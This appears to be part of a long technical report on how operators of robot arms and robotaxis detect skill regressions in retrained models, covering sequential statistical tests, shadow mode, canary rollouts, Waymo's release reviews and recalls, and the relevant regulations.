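All these figures assume that the attempts are independent. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials may be correlated because they share equipment, operators or a continuous run. Suppose the new version makes 155 attempts on five arms, 31 on each, and 5% of the variation in its results comes from differences between the arms, such as a camera mounted slightly off centre. By a standard formula, those attempts provide only as much information as 62 independent ones. Running both versions on every arm removes much of this problem, because the badly mounted camera then affects both.

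### Stopping as soon as the evidence suffices

A tester who sees the new version fail its first six attempts will not want to make 149 more. But an ordinary test's 5% error rate applies only if the tester checks the results once, after a fixed number of attempts. Checking after every attempt and stopping at the first significant result makes a false alarm more likely, because each check is another chance for one. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) applied Barnard's test, a standard test for comparing success rates, after each simulated attempt, and the false alarm rate rose above the intended 5%.

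Sequential tests allow a decision after any attempt while keeping the total error rate at a level fixed in advance. The simplest is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose the operator knows from long experience that the old version succeeds 90% of the time, and wants to know whether the new one has fallen to 80%. The operator keeps a running ratio that starts at 1. A failure is twice as likely at 80% as at 90% (20% against 10%), so each failure doubles the ratio. Each success multiplies it by 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.89. With the error rates used above, the operator reports a regression if the ratio reaches 16 and passes the skill if it drops below 0.21. Four failures at the start would be enough to report a regression, and 14 straight successes would be enough to pass the skill.

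By Wald's approximation, this test takes an average of 37 attempts for a skill that has not changed, so 50 unchanged skills would need about 1,850. The reduction in attempts depends on knowing the old success rate, and operators have an advantage over most researchers here because the old version has been working for months. But its success rate in the field has to match its rate on the test bench. If the old version succeeds 90% of the time in warehouses and 95% on the bench, a test that uses the 90% figure will be too lenient.

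Testers can use STEP, a method from Snyder and colleagues, when both success rates are unknown. The tester sets a maximum number of attempts and divides the 5% error allowance evenly among them, so each step of a test with a maximum of 500 attempts has an allowance of 0.01%. Before the trials begin, a computer program works out which combinations of successes by the old and new policies would justify stopping at each step without exceeding the total allowance up to that point.

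In one test on a real two-armed robot, Snyder and colleagues compared two versions of a towel-folding policy saved at different points in the same training run. The version with more training succeeded in 92% of 50 attempts and the other in 56%. Their method, STEP, would have detected the difference after 19 to 23 attempts with each version, depending on the maximum number of attempts allowed. STEP works in either direction, so it would have detected a regression of the same size just as quickly.

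The researchers still could not confirm small differences. They tested a policy that put a carrot on a plate under two sets of conditions, one more often cluttered with other objects, and it succeeded in 68% and 59% of 100 attempts. No method they tried could determine whether the clutter had a real effect. They calculated that, if the true rates equalled the observed ones, a confident answer could take up to 500 attempts, about ten times the usual number in the field.

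STEP stops early when two versions differ, but it usually runs to the maximum number of trials when they are equally good. Most skills probably change little in a typical retraining, so an operator would save the most time on the few that change substantially. An undecided result also doesn't show that the new version has kept the skill. If both versions really succeed 90% of the time, showing that the new one is at most ten percentage points worse takes about 112 attempts per version in a test with a fixed number of trials. Showing that it is at most five points worse takes about 446.

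### Giving credit for part of a task

Partial credit, such as half marks for an arm that slices half an apple, can serve the same purpose as the margins in driving tests. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed a sequential test called N-SCORE that accepts any score from 0 to 1. To look for a regression, a tester would update the evidence *X* after each pair of attempts as

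new *X* = *X* × [ 1 + ξ (old version's score − new version's score) ]

*X* starts at 1, and the tester reports a regression when it reaches 20 (1 divided by the 5% error rate). The factor ξ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each pair changes *X*, and the method adjusts ξ using earlier results. If the new version is at least as good as the old one, *X* does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20, however often the tester checks. With ξ fixed at 0.5, eight pairs in which the old version succeeds and the new one fails would be enough to report a regression, because 1.5⁸ is about 26.

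The researchers applied the test to real-robot results from the Toyota study, which compared pretrained policies with policies trained on one task. The Toyota study included 50 attempts per policy on each task.

| Task | Attempts per policy, success or failure only (STEP) | Attempts per policy, partial credit (N-SCORE) |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a bike rotor | Undecided after 50 | Undecided after 50 |
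| Slicing an apple | Undecided after 50 | 29 |
| Cleaning up litter | Undecided after 50 | 36 |
| Clearing a counter | 23 | 16 |
| Setting up breakfast | 15 | 12 |

Over both policies and all five tasks, partial credit reduced the total from 500 attempts to 286, compared with 376 for STEP.

Partial credit can also hide a regression in the last step of a task. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two different policies on closing a laptop. Both nearly closed the lid in at least 24 of 25 attempts, but one closed it fully 17 times and the other 7 times. Their success rates differed by 40 points (68% and 28%), while their progress scores differed by only 12 (92% and 80%). If a retrained version went from the first result to the second, its progress score would make the loss look much smaller than it was, so an operator needs both scores for each skill.

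### Which robots, places and combinations to test

The Toyota study includes a case much like an unwanted update. When the researchers fine-tuned their pretrained policy on individual tasks, its average success across 16 simulated tasks rose above that of the single-task policies. But on one task, turning a cup upside down, its success rate fell to 33.5%, far below both its rate before fine-tuning and that of the single-task policy. In 89 of 200 attempts, the robot did not leave its starting pose. The freezing disappeared under altered test conditions, but the fine-tuned policy then did worse than the single-task policy at stacking plates. Testing under only one set of conditions would have missed one of these problems. The researchers corrected for comparing several policies on each task but not for the number of tasks, so a few individual results may be due to chance.

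After finishing the evaluations, they also found a mistake in how they had scaled the pretraining data. Even careful physical trials can show that a policy performs poorly without identifying the cause.

Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, researchers used the shared benchmark RoboColosseum to compare five robot policies and three general AI models at 124 sites, including offices, homes and factories, with up to 30 full-time operators. In one part of the study, two anonymous models attempted the same task in turn on the same robot, and the operator judged which did better. This design follows *RoboArena* (2025), which collected such comparisons from a decentralised network of evaluators. The ranking reached about 90% agreement with the full results after 400 to 500 comparisons when the researchers chose the most informative pairs of models, and after roughly 1,000 when they chose pairs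 at random.

That part of the study is good for ranking models but not for finding a lost skill, because each of its 5,699 comparisons used a different task. In the second part, which is closer to a release test, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned the five policies on 100 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks and tested each policy 25 times on each task. By the formula above, 25 attempts per version can reliably detect a fall in success rate from 90% to 60%, but would miss a fall from 90% to 80% about three times in four.

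The rankings also changed with the type of robot. One policy did best on a low-cost single arm, while another did best on both a research arm and a two-armed robot. The rankings agreed only weakly, scoring 0.24 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The policies were different models, not successive versions of one model, so the result provides little direct evidence about regressions. It does suggest that an operator with several types of robot shouldn't rely on tests on only one of them.

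Humanoids are harder to test because they still fail so often. None of the policies completed any of the five tasks set for the Unitree G1, a walking humanoid, although their average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%. If the old version never completes a task, the new version's success rate cannot be lower. Testers can still detect whether the new version makes less partial progress or fails more dangerously. In the trials with two-armed robots, the researchers stopped testing one policy on a drawer task after a single attempt, for safety reasons, and another on a microwave task after nine.

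Robots also chain skills together, so the chains need testing too. If an arm picks up a box and then tapes it shut, a new version might still pick up the box every time but hold it at a slightly different angle, so that the taping fails. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) examines what to test when one skill in such a chain is updated, and reports that earlier work on skill libraries had not formalised the problem. Fifty skills form 2,450 ordered pairs, so operators have to choose which sequences to test, based on what their robots do.

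Automation reduces the labor that large trials require. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a system that tests policies on real robots around the clock with little human involvement, and reports results that closely match those of trials run by people. But an operator that automates its scoring has to check that the scores are accurate and needs a way to reset the scene after the robot spills something.

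### What a commercial maker has published

Physical Intelligence sells access to its general-purpose robot models, and in February 2026 it published two customers' accounts of using successive versions (Physical Intelligence, 2026). Weave Robotics, whose robots fold laundry in a San Francisco laundromat, reported that the robots worked autonomously for more of the time with π0.6 than with π0.5. Adding Weave's own data to the pretraining cut missed grasps by 42% and interventions by remote staff by 50%. Ultra, whose robots pack online orders in warehouses, reported a higher success rate with π0.6 and showed 95% confidence intervals.

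These comparisons of two versions on commercial work are useful evidence that the newer one was better overall. The post doesn't give the number of attempts or break the figures down by kind of garment or package, so the totals could hide a loss of skill with long sleeves, for example. It also doesn't describe any test that a new version must pass before customers' robots run it, or a rule for holding one back. By contrast, Kodiak's Otis named a test period, a mileage and the people who decide.

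On 13 October 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a beta service that lets customers upload data, fine-tune its models and run them on their own robots from the company's cloud. The company may have no tests for the skills customers add this way, so a customer who moves to a newer base model will probably have to fine-tune again and repeat the trials on its own robots.

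## How a release is approved and staged

After a new version passes its simulations and bench trials, an operator taking every precaution would first run it silently on working robots, then drive with it while a person stands ready to take over, then use it to carry the operator's own employees, and then give it to a canary group in ordinary service. The operator would then extend it to growing shares of the fleet and from one city to the next. Operators say little about which of these steps a routine retraining goes through. Most public accounts concern larger changes, such as a new city or a new type of car, so they may overstate how cautiously operators release ordinary updates.

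### Running the new model without letting it act

In shadow mode, the new model runs on a working robot and receives live sensor data, but the old version or a human driver stays in control. A program records what the new model would have done and compares it with what the robot did. Unlike a simulation, shadow mode uses real sensor data from scenes that nobody selected in advance, so it can reveal situations that no test covers. It also shows whether the model runs fast enough on the robot's own computer, although running two models at once requires spare computing power.

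Tesla is the best-known user of shadow mode. At an investor event in April 2019, Andrej Karpathy, then the company's head of AI, described a network that predicted when a car in the next lane was about to cut in. Tesla ran the network in shadow mode on customers' cars and collected its false alarms and the cut-ins it missed. Engineers added those cases to the training data, and after several rounds they let the network influence the driving. Shadow mode suits this kind of prediction because the other car's movement shows within a few seconds whether the prediction was right, and the prediction doesn't affect that car's driver.

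A decision to brake or steer can't be fully evaluated from the log, because the new model's choices don't affect the truck. As in open-loop replay, engineers can see from the log that the new version would have braked half a second later for a cyclist, but not what it would have done next, when the truck would have been closer and moving faster.

A simple calculation shows how much this can hide. Suppose the new model makes a bad choice in a fraction ε of the situations that the old version gets into and otherwise chooses as the old version does. Over *T* decisions, shadow mode will record about ε*T* bad choices. If the new model were in control, its first bad choice could lead into situations it can't handle, and in the worst case every later choice would be bad too. A first mistake at decision *t* spoils the remaining *T* − *t* decisions, so the expected number of bad choices could be as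 high as about

ε*T*² ÷ 2

If ε is one in 1,000 and a truck makes 100 decisions in ten seconds, shadow mode records an average of 0.1 bad choices in that time. The model in control might average anywhere from 0.1 to 5, depending on how well it recovers from its own errors, which shadow mode cannot test.

Shadow mode is still a natural regression test when the old version is driving. Both versions process the same scene at the same moment, so a lost skill appears as a disagreement in which the old version was right. These cases are hard to find because a fleet that drives a million miles a day and records one disagreement every 100 miles produces 10,000 a day, many of which will be improvements that the retraining was meant to bring. The comparison is less informative for robot arms. The hidden model might propose closing the gripper a centimetre further left, but nobody learns whether the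 cup would have slipped.

### From a safety driver to the whole fleet

Once the new model controls the vehicle, other drivers react to what it does, and its choices act through real brakes and tyres. Let's Talk Self-Driving, an old Waymo campaign site, says the company sent new software to a few vehicles first so that its most experienced drivers could try it on a private track. On public roads, a safety driver who takes over to protect a cyclist, for example, also ends the test, so Waymo has to simulate what would have happened next. Safety drivers also quietly solve other problems, such as moving a car that has stopped in an awkward place.

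Those problems show up when the driver's seat is empty and the car has to finish every trip by itself or with remote help. Waymo's first passengers at this stage are usually its own staff. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the company's robotaxis at first used freeways only with a safety driver, then carried employees without one in Phoenix from 2024, and later took paying customers. Popular Science's *Waymo plans to put autonomous taxis on freeways ‘in the coming weeks’* reports that the employees commented on the service and the ride, and that Waymo planned to analyse their comments before opening the rides to the public.

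Waymo repeated the pattern with its sixth-generation driving system, which runs on a new vehicle called the Ojai. eWeek's *Waymo Begins Deploying Next-Gen Ojai Robotaxis in the US* (2026) describes employee trips in San Francisco and Los Angeles in February 2026. Public riders followed some months later, riding free at first while Waymo gathered their feedback, according to Pulse 2.0's *Waymo Begins Public Rider Rollout for New Ojai Robotaxi*. A Waymo spokesperson told The Colorado Sun (2026) that employee-only trips in Denver were the step before opening the service to everyone.

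Regular riders can notice things that a pass-or-fail test misses, such as a car that brakes harder than it did last month or leaves less room beside parked cars. But there are few employee riders, and they have reason to be patient with their employer's product. These examples also all concern new roads, cities or vehicles, and none describes employees trying a routine retrained version before customers get it. Waymo says it applies the same safety analysis to safety-relevant software updates as to new areas and vehicles, but that refers to the review on paper.

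The careful sequence also did not make freeway driving completely safe. In April and May 2026, Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

A canary group carries ordinary customers at all hours, while the rest of the fleet stays on the old version and provides a comparison in the same weeks and weather. In *Staged rollouts become safety evidence*, Sanghi (2026), an engineer at the industrial-vehicle company Cyngn, recommends "health gates" between steps. Each gate has a set of signals, limits for them and an observation period, all agreed beforehand, and the operator may expand the rollout only if every signal stays within its limits. One of his example signals is the time within which the software finishes 95% of its processing cycles. An update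 can work correctly but run slightly too slowly on one hardware configuration, causing dropouts that look random across a whole fleet. The pattern is easier to see in a small group, provided it includes a vehicle with that configuration.

Signals like these reveal faults in the systems around the model. A truck may brake late for cyclists without any restarts or missed deadlines, so an operator also needs gates based on driving, such as the rate of hard braking or the smallest distance kept from a cyclist. Sanghi's limits are illustrative, and he gives no figures on how many bad updates such gates have stopped.

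Expanding a rollout to more vehicles and cities exposes the new version to more conditions. An operator has to choose how to spread the first vehicles. If they all work in Phoenix, they collect many miles in similar conditions but may see hardly any rain. If they are spread over ten cities, they meet more variety but drive a tenth of the miles in each. Expanding the rollout also leaves fewer vehicles on the old version for comparison. At 10% there are nine vehicles on the old version for every one on the new, at 90% the ratio is reversed, and after the last step no vehicles remain on the old version. An operator could keep a few vehicles on the old version for some weeks longer, but this would delay any safety fixes the new version contains.

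### How Waymo decides

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written by Waymo staff, is the fullest public account of how a release is approved. It sets out twelve criteria that the company uses to review a release candidate for a particular vehicle, use and place.

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, gaps in the design and foreseeable misuse |
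| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each written requirement has passed its tests |
| Collision avoidance testing | Performance in emergencies that others cause, against a reference human driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
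| Rules of the road compliance | Scores in traffic-law scenarios and expected rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users interactions | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity assessment | Coverage of situations that could cause serious injury, and performance in them |
| Conservative severity estimates | Known bugs, each judged by its worst plausible outcome |
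| Risk management | Risks that remain above "very low", and whether staff resolve them on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring of cars in service, with the power to suspend all or part of it |

Most of these criteria have the same gap as the collision-avoidance tests, because they compare the candidate with a fixed target or a human driver instead of the current version. The clearest exception is predicted collision risk. Reviewers combine real collisions and near misses with simulated ones, then examine how confident they are in the difference from the human benchmark, whether predicted performance is worse than in earlier releases and which engineering changes explain any decline, and how the candidate behaves in particular types of interaction.

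A regression confined to one rare situation would be hard to see in the overall collision rate. Suppose the predicted rate is two collisions per million miles, and a cyclist crosses a highway in front of a truck once every ten million miles. A version that hits every such cyclist would raise the rate by 0.1, or 5%. If the estimate rests on 100 collisions, chance alone moves it by about 10%. The analysis by type of interaction could still find the regression if the data included such a cyclist.

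Waymo's reviewers also see a "hillclimbing report", a collection of measures that engineers can take often and compare between releases. It helps confirm that a change improved performance as intended and had the expected effects. The report is the part of the review most obviously designed to compare versions, but it only informs the decision and isn't one of the twelve criteria. Because engineers can take these measures often, they cover common situations almost by definition.

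Waymo counts driving by earlier approved versions as evidence for a new version if it considers the data still "behaviorally relevant". This is sensible, because a version that had to start from zero miles could never collect enough evidence before the next one replaced it. But counting an earlier version's encounters with cyclists assumes that retraining did not change how the system behaves around cyclists, which is one of the things the review should check. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that the weight given to each source may depend on how much the system has changed.

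The high severity criterion addresses the weakness in premise 1 that a suite can only contain situations someone has thought of. Waymo tracks how quickly its engineers discover new kinds of dangerous scenario. If they keep finding them, the list of known scenarios is incomplete, but if they find few, either the list may be nearly complete or they may be searching in the same places each time.

No single criterion can formally veto a release. Favarò and colleagues argue that decision-makers should weigh all the evidence together because no single method can cover every risk, though they note that one event can still block a deployment and has done so before. If a candidate has lost one rare skill, the loss might show up weakly under one of the twelve criteria and not at all under the others. Someone then has to be willing to stop the release because of that one weak sign, and the more the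 decision relies on an overall impression, the more it depends on who makes it.

Three levels of Waymo staff take part in approving a release. Each method has an owner, who runs it, proposes targets and writes a report on the candidate. A steering committee of senior technical and management leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A safety board approves the targets before the evaluation starts and makes the final decision on the release. A separate Waymo team, led by safety experts who don't run the methods, documents and challenges the reasoning behind the process, and another internal reviewer checks that team's work.

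The board also decides how to release the version, using four controls. It can limit the ODD, for example by leaving out dense fog until the evidence is better. It sets gradual rollout windows across the fleet and in each area, following a plan written for that release. It caps the total mileage, and it divides that mileage between cities according to how well the system is understood in each. If two cities are both within the ODD's rainfall limits but one gets far more rain, a cautious board could allow fewer miles in the rainier one.

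The mileage cap limits harm directly. If a hidden fault causes one serious collision every five million miles, a cap of one million miles keeps the expected number of these collisions to 0.2. The cap also limits how much the operator learns, because the fault will probably not cause a collision within that mileage.

Engineers use extra monitoring during the rollout to check the review, comparing the cars' behaviour with the predictions that led to the approval. For instance, if they predicted three hard stops per 1,000 miles and the first cars make six, the prediction was wrong even if nobody was hurt. This could expose a simulator whose results were too favourable, which further simulation would not reveal.

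Favarò and colleagues do not publish thresholds for the twelve criteria, the size of the first group of cars, or the length of the rollout windows. They argue that companies and regulators should agree on what to measure before agreeing on minimum scores. That order is reasonable, but until they have agreed on both, outsiders can judge only Waymo's procedure, not whether a given candidate deserved to pass.

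### Tesla's customers and smaller fleets

Tesla, by contrast, gave test versions of Full Self-Driving to selected owners first, and in 2021 it began to choose many of them by a safe-driving score. By the end of 2022, any owner in North America who had paid for the software could ask for it. These customers act as safety drivers without the training, on far more roads than a company's own test drivers could cover. The first group for a new version is therefore large and varied, and every car has a driver who is supposed to take over when needed.

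The extra exposure is an advantage for premise 3, but the data have weaknesses. Owners choose when to switch the system on, so they may leave it off in the difficult places where a regression would matter most. They also take over for many reasons, including impatience. Customers chosen for careful driving may not be typical of later customers. Exposure also doesn't help if nobody treats the behaviour as a fault, as happened for more than a year with Tesla's rolling stops.

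Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, was unusually open about what changed in each release. Its public note *09.04.23* (2023) describes software that had gone to its whole driverless fleet. The release gave pedestrians more space, made the cars more polite when overtaking cyclists, smoothed braking at red lights and extended the system's ability to handle steep roads. Residents could read about intended changes in driving behavior, which Waymo's recall reports would mention only if they led to a defect. The release also combined new versions of several components. If cyclists had started to complain, engineers would have had to work out which component was responsible, and perhaps release them again one at a time.

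Small fleets get less from a gradual rollout. Kodiak had 36 vehicles in 2024, so a 5% canary group would be fewer than two trucks. Even with two, one broken sensor could look like a regression, and both trucks might spend the week on the same quiet route. Such an operator has to rely mostly on supervised miles and tests before release.

Operators of robot arms can stage a release by customer site instead of by city. Remote workers who step in when an arm gets stuck play a role similar to that of safety drivers, and the number of interventions per hour is a convenient gate for the release. If the model runs in the maker's cloud, as in the service that Physical Intelligence announced in October 2026, switching a small share of robots to the new version is technically easy, but so is switching all of them at once.

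### How fast a version spreads

Recall reports give some of the few public dates for Waymo's rollouts. In the United States a recall can consist of just a software update and a report to NHTSA. The table uses NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Reports* 24E-049 (2024), 25E-034 (2025) and 25E084 (2025), and the June 2026 remedy for freeway construction zones. In the last row, the mid-September start comes from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, and the end date comes from The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

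| Problem addressed | First vehicles | Last vehicles | Time taken | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with poles | 29 May 2024 | 3 June 2024 | 5 days | 672 |
| Collisions with gates and chains | 7 November 2024 | 26 December 2024 | 49 days | 1,212 |
| Passing stopped school buses | 5 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 12 days | 3,067 |
| Freeway construction zones | 16 June 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 13 days | 3,871 |
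| Police directing traffic by hand | mid-September 2026 | 6 November 2026 | about 7 weeks | 4,488 |

Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) describes an earlier fix that took 23 days to reach the fleet after two cars hit the same badly towed pickup truck.

The pole remedy shows that Waymo can update several hundred cars within a week, so remedies may go out faster than ordinary releases. The school bus remedy was a hotfix that Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send outside the normal release schedule. The faulty software it replaced has a release date of 20 August 2025 but was "broadly deployed" only in mid-September, about four weeks later. The gates-and-chains update is probably the best guide to an ordinary rollout, even though it appears in a recall report, because Waymo decided to hold that recall in May 2025, more than four months after the update had reached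 every car. That release took seven weeks. The remedy for police directing traffic took about as long, so a recall does not guarantee a fast rollout.

A rollout's start and end dates do not show how quickly cars were updated in between. In the 13 days of the June rollout, Waymo might have updated about 300 cars a day from the start, or updated 50 cars, watched them for eleven days, and then updated the other 3,800 in two. Only the second plan would have given engineers much time to notice a fault while it affected few cars.

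The June rollout also shows how two of the board's controls can interfere with each other. Waymo had restricted freeway driving after the construction-zone incidents and began to allow it again on 25 June, nine days after the first cars got the new software. The restriction was prudent, but it meant that the early steps of the rollout could reveal new faults on city streets and do little to test whether the updated cars now handled freeway construction zones correctly.

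A restriction can take effect well before a remedy is ready. After a Waymo car drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio in spring 2026, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while still developing a remedy, and every affected car had these interim measures by 20 April, according to NHTSA.

### What the rules require

UN Regulation No. 156 requires vehicle makers to run a management system for software updates, and the international standard ISO 24089 adds guidance on how to engineer and govern them. Sanghi points out that neither prescribes a rollout pattern, but he argues that releasing in steps, with a written decision at each one, is a convenient way to show an auditor that the maker controls its updates. The UN rule also requires that a vehicle can return to its earlier software or a safe state if an update fails or is interrupted. This requirement doesn't cover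 a model that installs correctly but drives worse than the one it replaced.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, ties approval more closely to the software. The maker records an identification number for the software relevant to the approval, and a change that affects the approval requires an extension or a new approval. The draft of a wider UN regulation on automated driving relies on an audited safety management system, a safety case (a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough) and monitoring after release. Under both, the maker must explain why a changed system is still safe. The United States does not apply these UN rules, so they do not cover Waymo's American fleet.

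China controls individual updates more directly. A mandatory national standard on vehicle software updates, GB 44496, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. In February 2025, the industry ministry and the market regulator told carmakers to file over-the-air updates with the authorities before sending them out, and to get approval for those that involve automated driving functions. That April, the ministry warned carmakers not to use remote updates to test driver-assistance systems on customers without approval, a practice close to Tesla's in North America. Filing has the same weakness as the UN rule's list of affected functions, because a maker can describe only the changes it knows about.

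American federal law requires no approval before an automated vehicle gets new software. The maker must report a safety defect once it has identified one, but by then the fix may already be on every car, as happened with the gates and chains.

California requires permits for autonomous vehicles. Under rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in 2026, a manufacturer must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply for commercial deployment, according to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*. The rules also let the DMV impose targeted restrictions on a company. On 11 November 2026, the DMV restricted Waymo's permits and barred its cars from the state's freeways after incidents with construction zones and traffic control, as MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported.

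A manufacturer also has to get the DMV's approval before certain changes, including any that enlarge the area where its vehicles drive. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) shows how slowly approvals can move compared with software releases. The DMV approved a larger area and the Ojai vehicle for Waymo on 21 November 2025, but the commission, which regulates paid passenger service, didn't approve Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for them until 14 August 2026. Waymo replaced the software on its whole driverless fleet in June 2026, between the two decisions. Area approvals therefore can't serve as a check on each retrained model, since a company may release several models under one approval.

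Voluntary standards deal more directly with changed models. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case that is kept current as the product changes, but leaves the methods to the maker. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles, including their training data and monitoring in service. An operator that follows either standard and retrains every few weeks has to explain each time why the evidence from the old weights still holds for the new ones. Neither standard specifies how many robots should run the new weights first, or for how long.

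## What a small first group can reveal: the arithmetic of rare situations

Premise 3 requires the canary group to encounter the situation that the new version handles badly, and to encounter it often enough for the version to fail. An operator can estimate how likely that is from the group's mileage and a few assumptions.

### The chance of at least one failure

Suppose the canary group drives *m* miles, meets a certain situation *r* times per mile and fails in a share *f* of those encounters. Each mile then has a chance *r f* of containing a failure, and the chance of *m* miles in a row without one is (1 − *r f*)ᵐ. When *r f* is small, this is almost exactly exp(−*m r f*), so

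chance of at least one failure = 1 − exp(−*m r f*)

The product *m r f* is the average number of failures to expect.

In a hypothetical fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, each car drives 150 miles a day, and 5% of the cars run the new version for a week, covering 157,500 miles. If a scooter rider swerves out of a crosswalk into a car's path once every 50,000 miles, the group meets an average of 3.15 such riders. If the new version fails in 20% of these encounters, the expected number of failures is 0.63, and the chance that the group finishes the week without one is exp(−0.63), or about 53%.

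For a 95% chance of at least one failure, the expected number of failures, *m r f*, has to be about 3, because exp(−3) is about 0.05. In this example, the 150 cars would have to drive 750,000 miles, which takes 33 days. After a full release, the fleet would drive 450,000 miles a day and fail about 1.8 times a day.

| Cars meet the situation once in | New version fails | Miles for a 95% chance of one failure | Time for 150 cars | Failures after full release |
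|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 20% | 15,000 | 16 hours | 90 a day |
| 50,000 miles | 100% | 150,000 | 7 days | 9 a day |
| 50,000 miles | 20% | 750,000 | 33 days | 1.8 a day |
| 1 million miles | 20% | 15 million | 22 months | one every 11 days |
| 10 million miles | 100% | 30 million | 3.6 years | one every 22 days |

The last row uses the frequency assumed earlier for a cyclist crossing a highway. A version that hit every such cyclist would have a 98% chance of finishing its week in the canary group without hitting one. If it were then released to the full fleet, it would hit one about every three weeks.

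The formula assumes that encounters are independent. If scooter riders tend to come in groups of three, the cars meet as many riders on average but on fewer occasions, and the chance of a week without a failure rises from 53% to 60%.

Exposure adds up over the steps of a phased rollout, so a rare failure becomes more likely to appear. Suppose the operator moves from 5% of the fleet to 20% and then 50%, with a week at each step. For the scooter riders, the chance of at least one failure is 47% after the first week and 96% after the second. For the highway cyclist, it is still only 21% when the operator takes the last step. Waymo took seven weeks to roll out its update for gates and chains. If the company updated its 1,212 cars at an even pace, and each drove 150 miles a day, the new version covered about 4.5 million miles before the last car got it. A fault that causes one failure per 1.5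 million miles would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once over that distance.

A version with the scooter fault drives 250,000 miles on average before it fails, whatever the size of the group. A canary group of 150 cars covers that distance in eleven days, and the full fleet of 3,000 covers it in 13 hours. Starting small reduces the number of failures after the first one. If the operator needs ten days to recognise the fault and withdraw the version, the canary group will fail about once more in that time, and the full fleet about 18 more times.

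Rare failures show up sooner in warehouse arms because the arms repeat their work so often. Ten arms that each pack 1,000 orders a day pack 10,000 between them. If one order in 2,000 has a torn bag and the new version drops a fifth of those, the group will drop one a day on average and has a 95% chance of dropping at least one within three days.

### One failure may not be a regression

Suppose the old version also failed with 5% of the scooter riders. If the 150 cars had stayed on it, they would have had at least one failure in 15% of weeks, compared with 47% on the new version. A week with a failure is only about three times as likely if the skill has declined. If one release in ten damages the skill this badly, the probability that a week with a failure reflects a real regression is only about 26%.

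The failure would be much stronger evidence if the operator knew that the old version almost never failed, which requires counting the encounters that went well. The full fleet meets about nine of these riders a day, or roughly 800 in three months. If the old version handled all of them safely, its true failure rate is probably below 0.4%, and its chance of failing in any of the canary group's three encounters would be at most about 1%. Triggers like Kodiak's could record such encounters if an engineer has written one for scooter riders.

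Tracking many rare situations at once also produces extra false alarms, just as testing many skills does for robot arms.

### How online services compare event counts

Companies that run websites and apps compare versions in the same way, with far more data. They give the new version to a small random share of users (the canary group), keep a control group on the old one, and count events such as crashes in both. *Canary analysis* (2018) describes a Google system that decides whether the canary group is meaningfully worse than the control, not whether either is healthy in absolute terms.

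*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix does this. Each time a title starts playing, the viewer's device sends a message to a central log, so a shortage of messages from the canary group means that some titles are failing to start. In one trial, a sequential test, like those for robot arms, detected such a bug after 11.08 seconds. The company's earlier tests, which were not sequential, would have taken 30 minutes or more.

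The Netflix team compares whole distributions as well as averages, because a few very long waits can annoy viewers more than a slightly longer typical wait. The same reasoning applies to the distance a robotaxi leaves to cyclists, where a few very close passes can matter more than a slightly smaller typical gap.

Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, compare versions by looking at which group each new event comes from. If the canary group has 5% of the traffic and both versions produce events equally often, it should supply 5% of the events. If the new version produces them *k* times as often, the group's share becomes

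0.05*k* ÷ (0.05*k* + 0.95)

The total number of events cancels out, so a busy evening or a rainstorm that affects both groups equally doesn't distort the comparison. At a streaming company, the method took less than a second to detect a bug that affected about 60% of devices.

The same method is very slow for the scooter riders. If the failure rate has risen from 5% to 20%, *k* is 4 and the canary group should supply 17% of the fleet's failures instead of 5%. With the error rates used earlier for robot arms, an operator would need about 37 failures across the whole fleet to confirm the difference. The fleet produces about 3.6 failures a week, so this would take about ten weeks.

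Lindon and Kallus (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, give a formula that shows how strongly speed depends on frequency. They consider events such as customer support calls and crash reports, and keep a running measure of the evidence that the rate has changed. If the old rate λ₀ is known and the new rate is λ, the natural logarithm of that measure eventually grows, per unit of time, by about

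λ ln(λ/λ₀) − (λ − λ₀)

As in the N-SCORE test for robot arms, the operator reports a change when the measure reaches 20, or when its logarithm reaches about 3. For the scooter failures, the canary group's rate rises from about 0.16 to 0.63 a week. The logarithm then grows by 0.4 a week and reaches 3 in about seven and a half weeks. If instead the group's cars stopped hard once every 100 miles, and the new version quadrupled that rate, the test would take about seven and a half minutes. Detecting even a 10% rise in hard stops would take less than three days. Real tests take somewhat longer because nobody knows the size of the change in advance.

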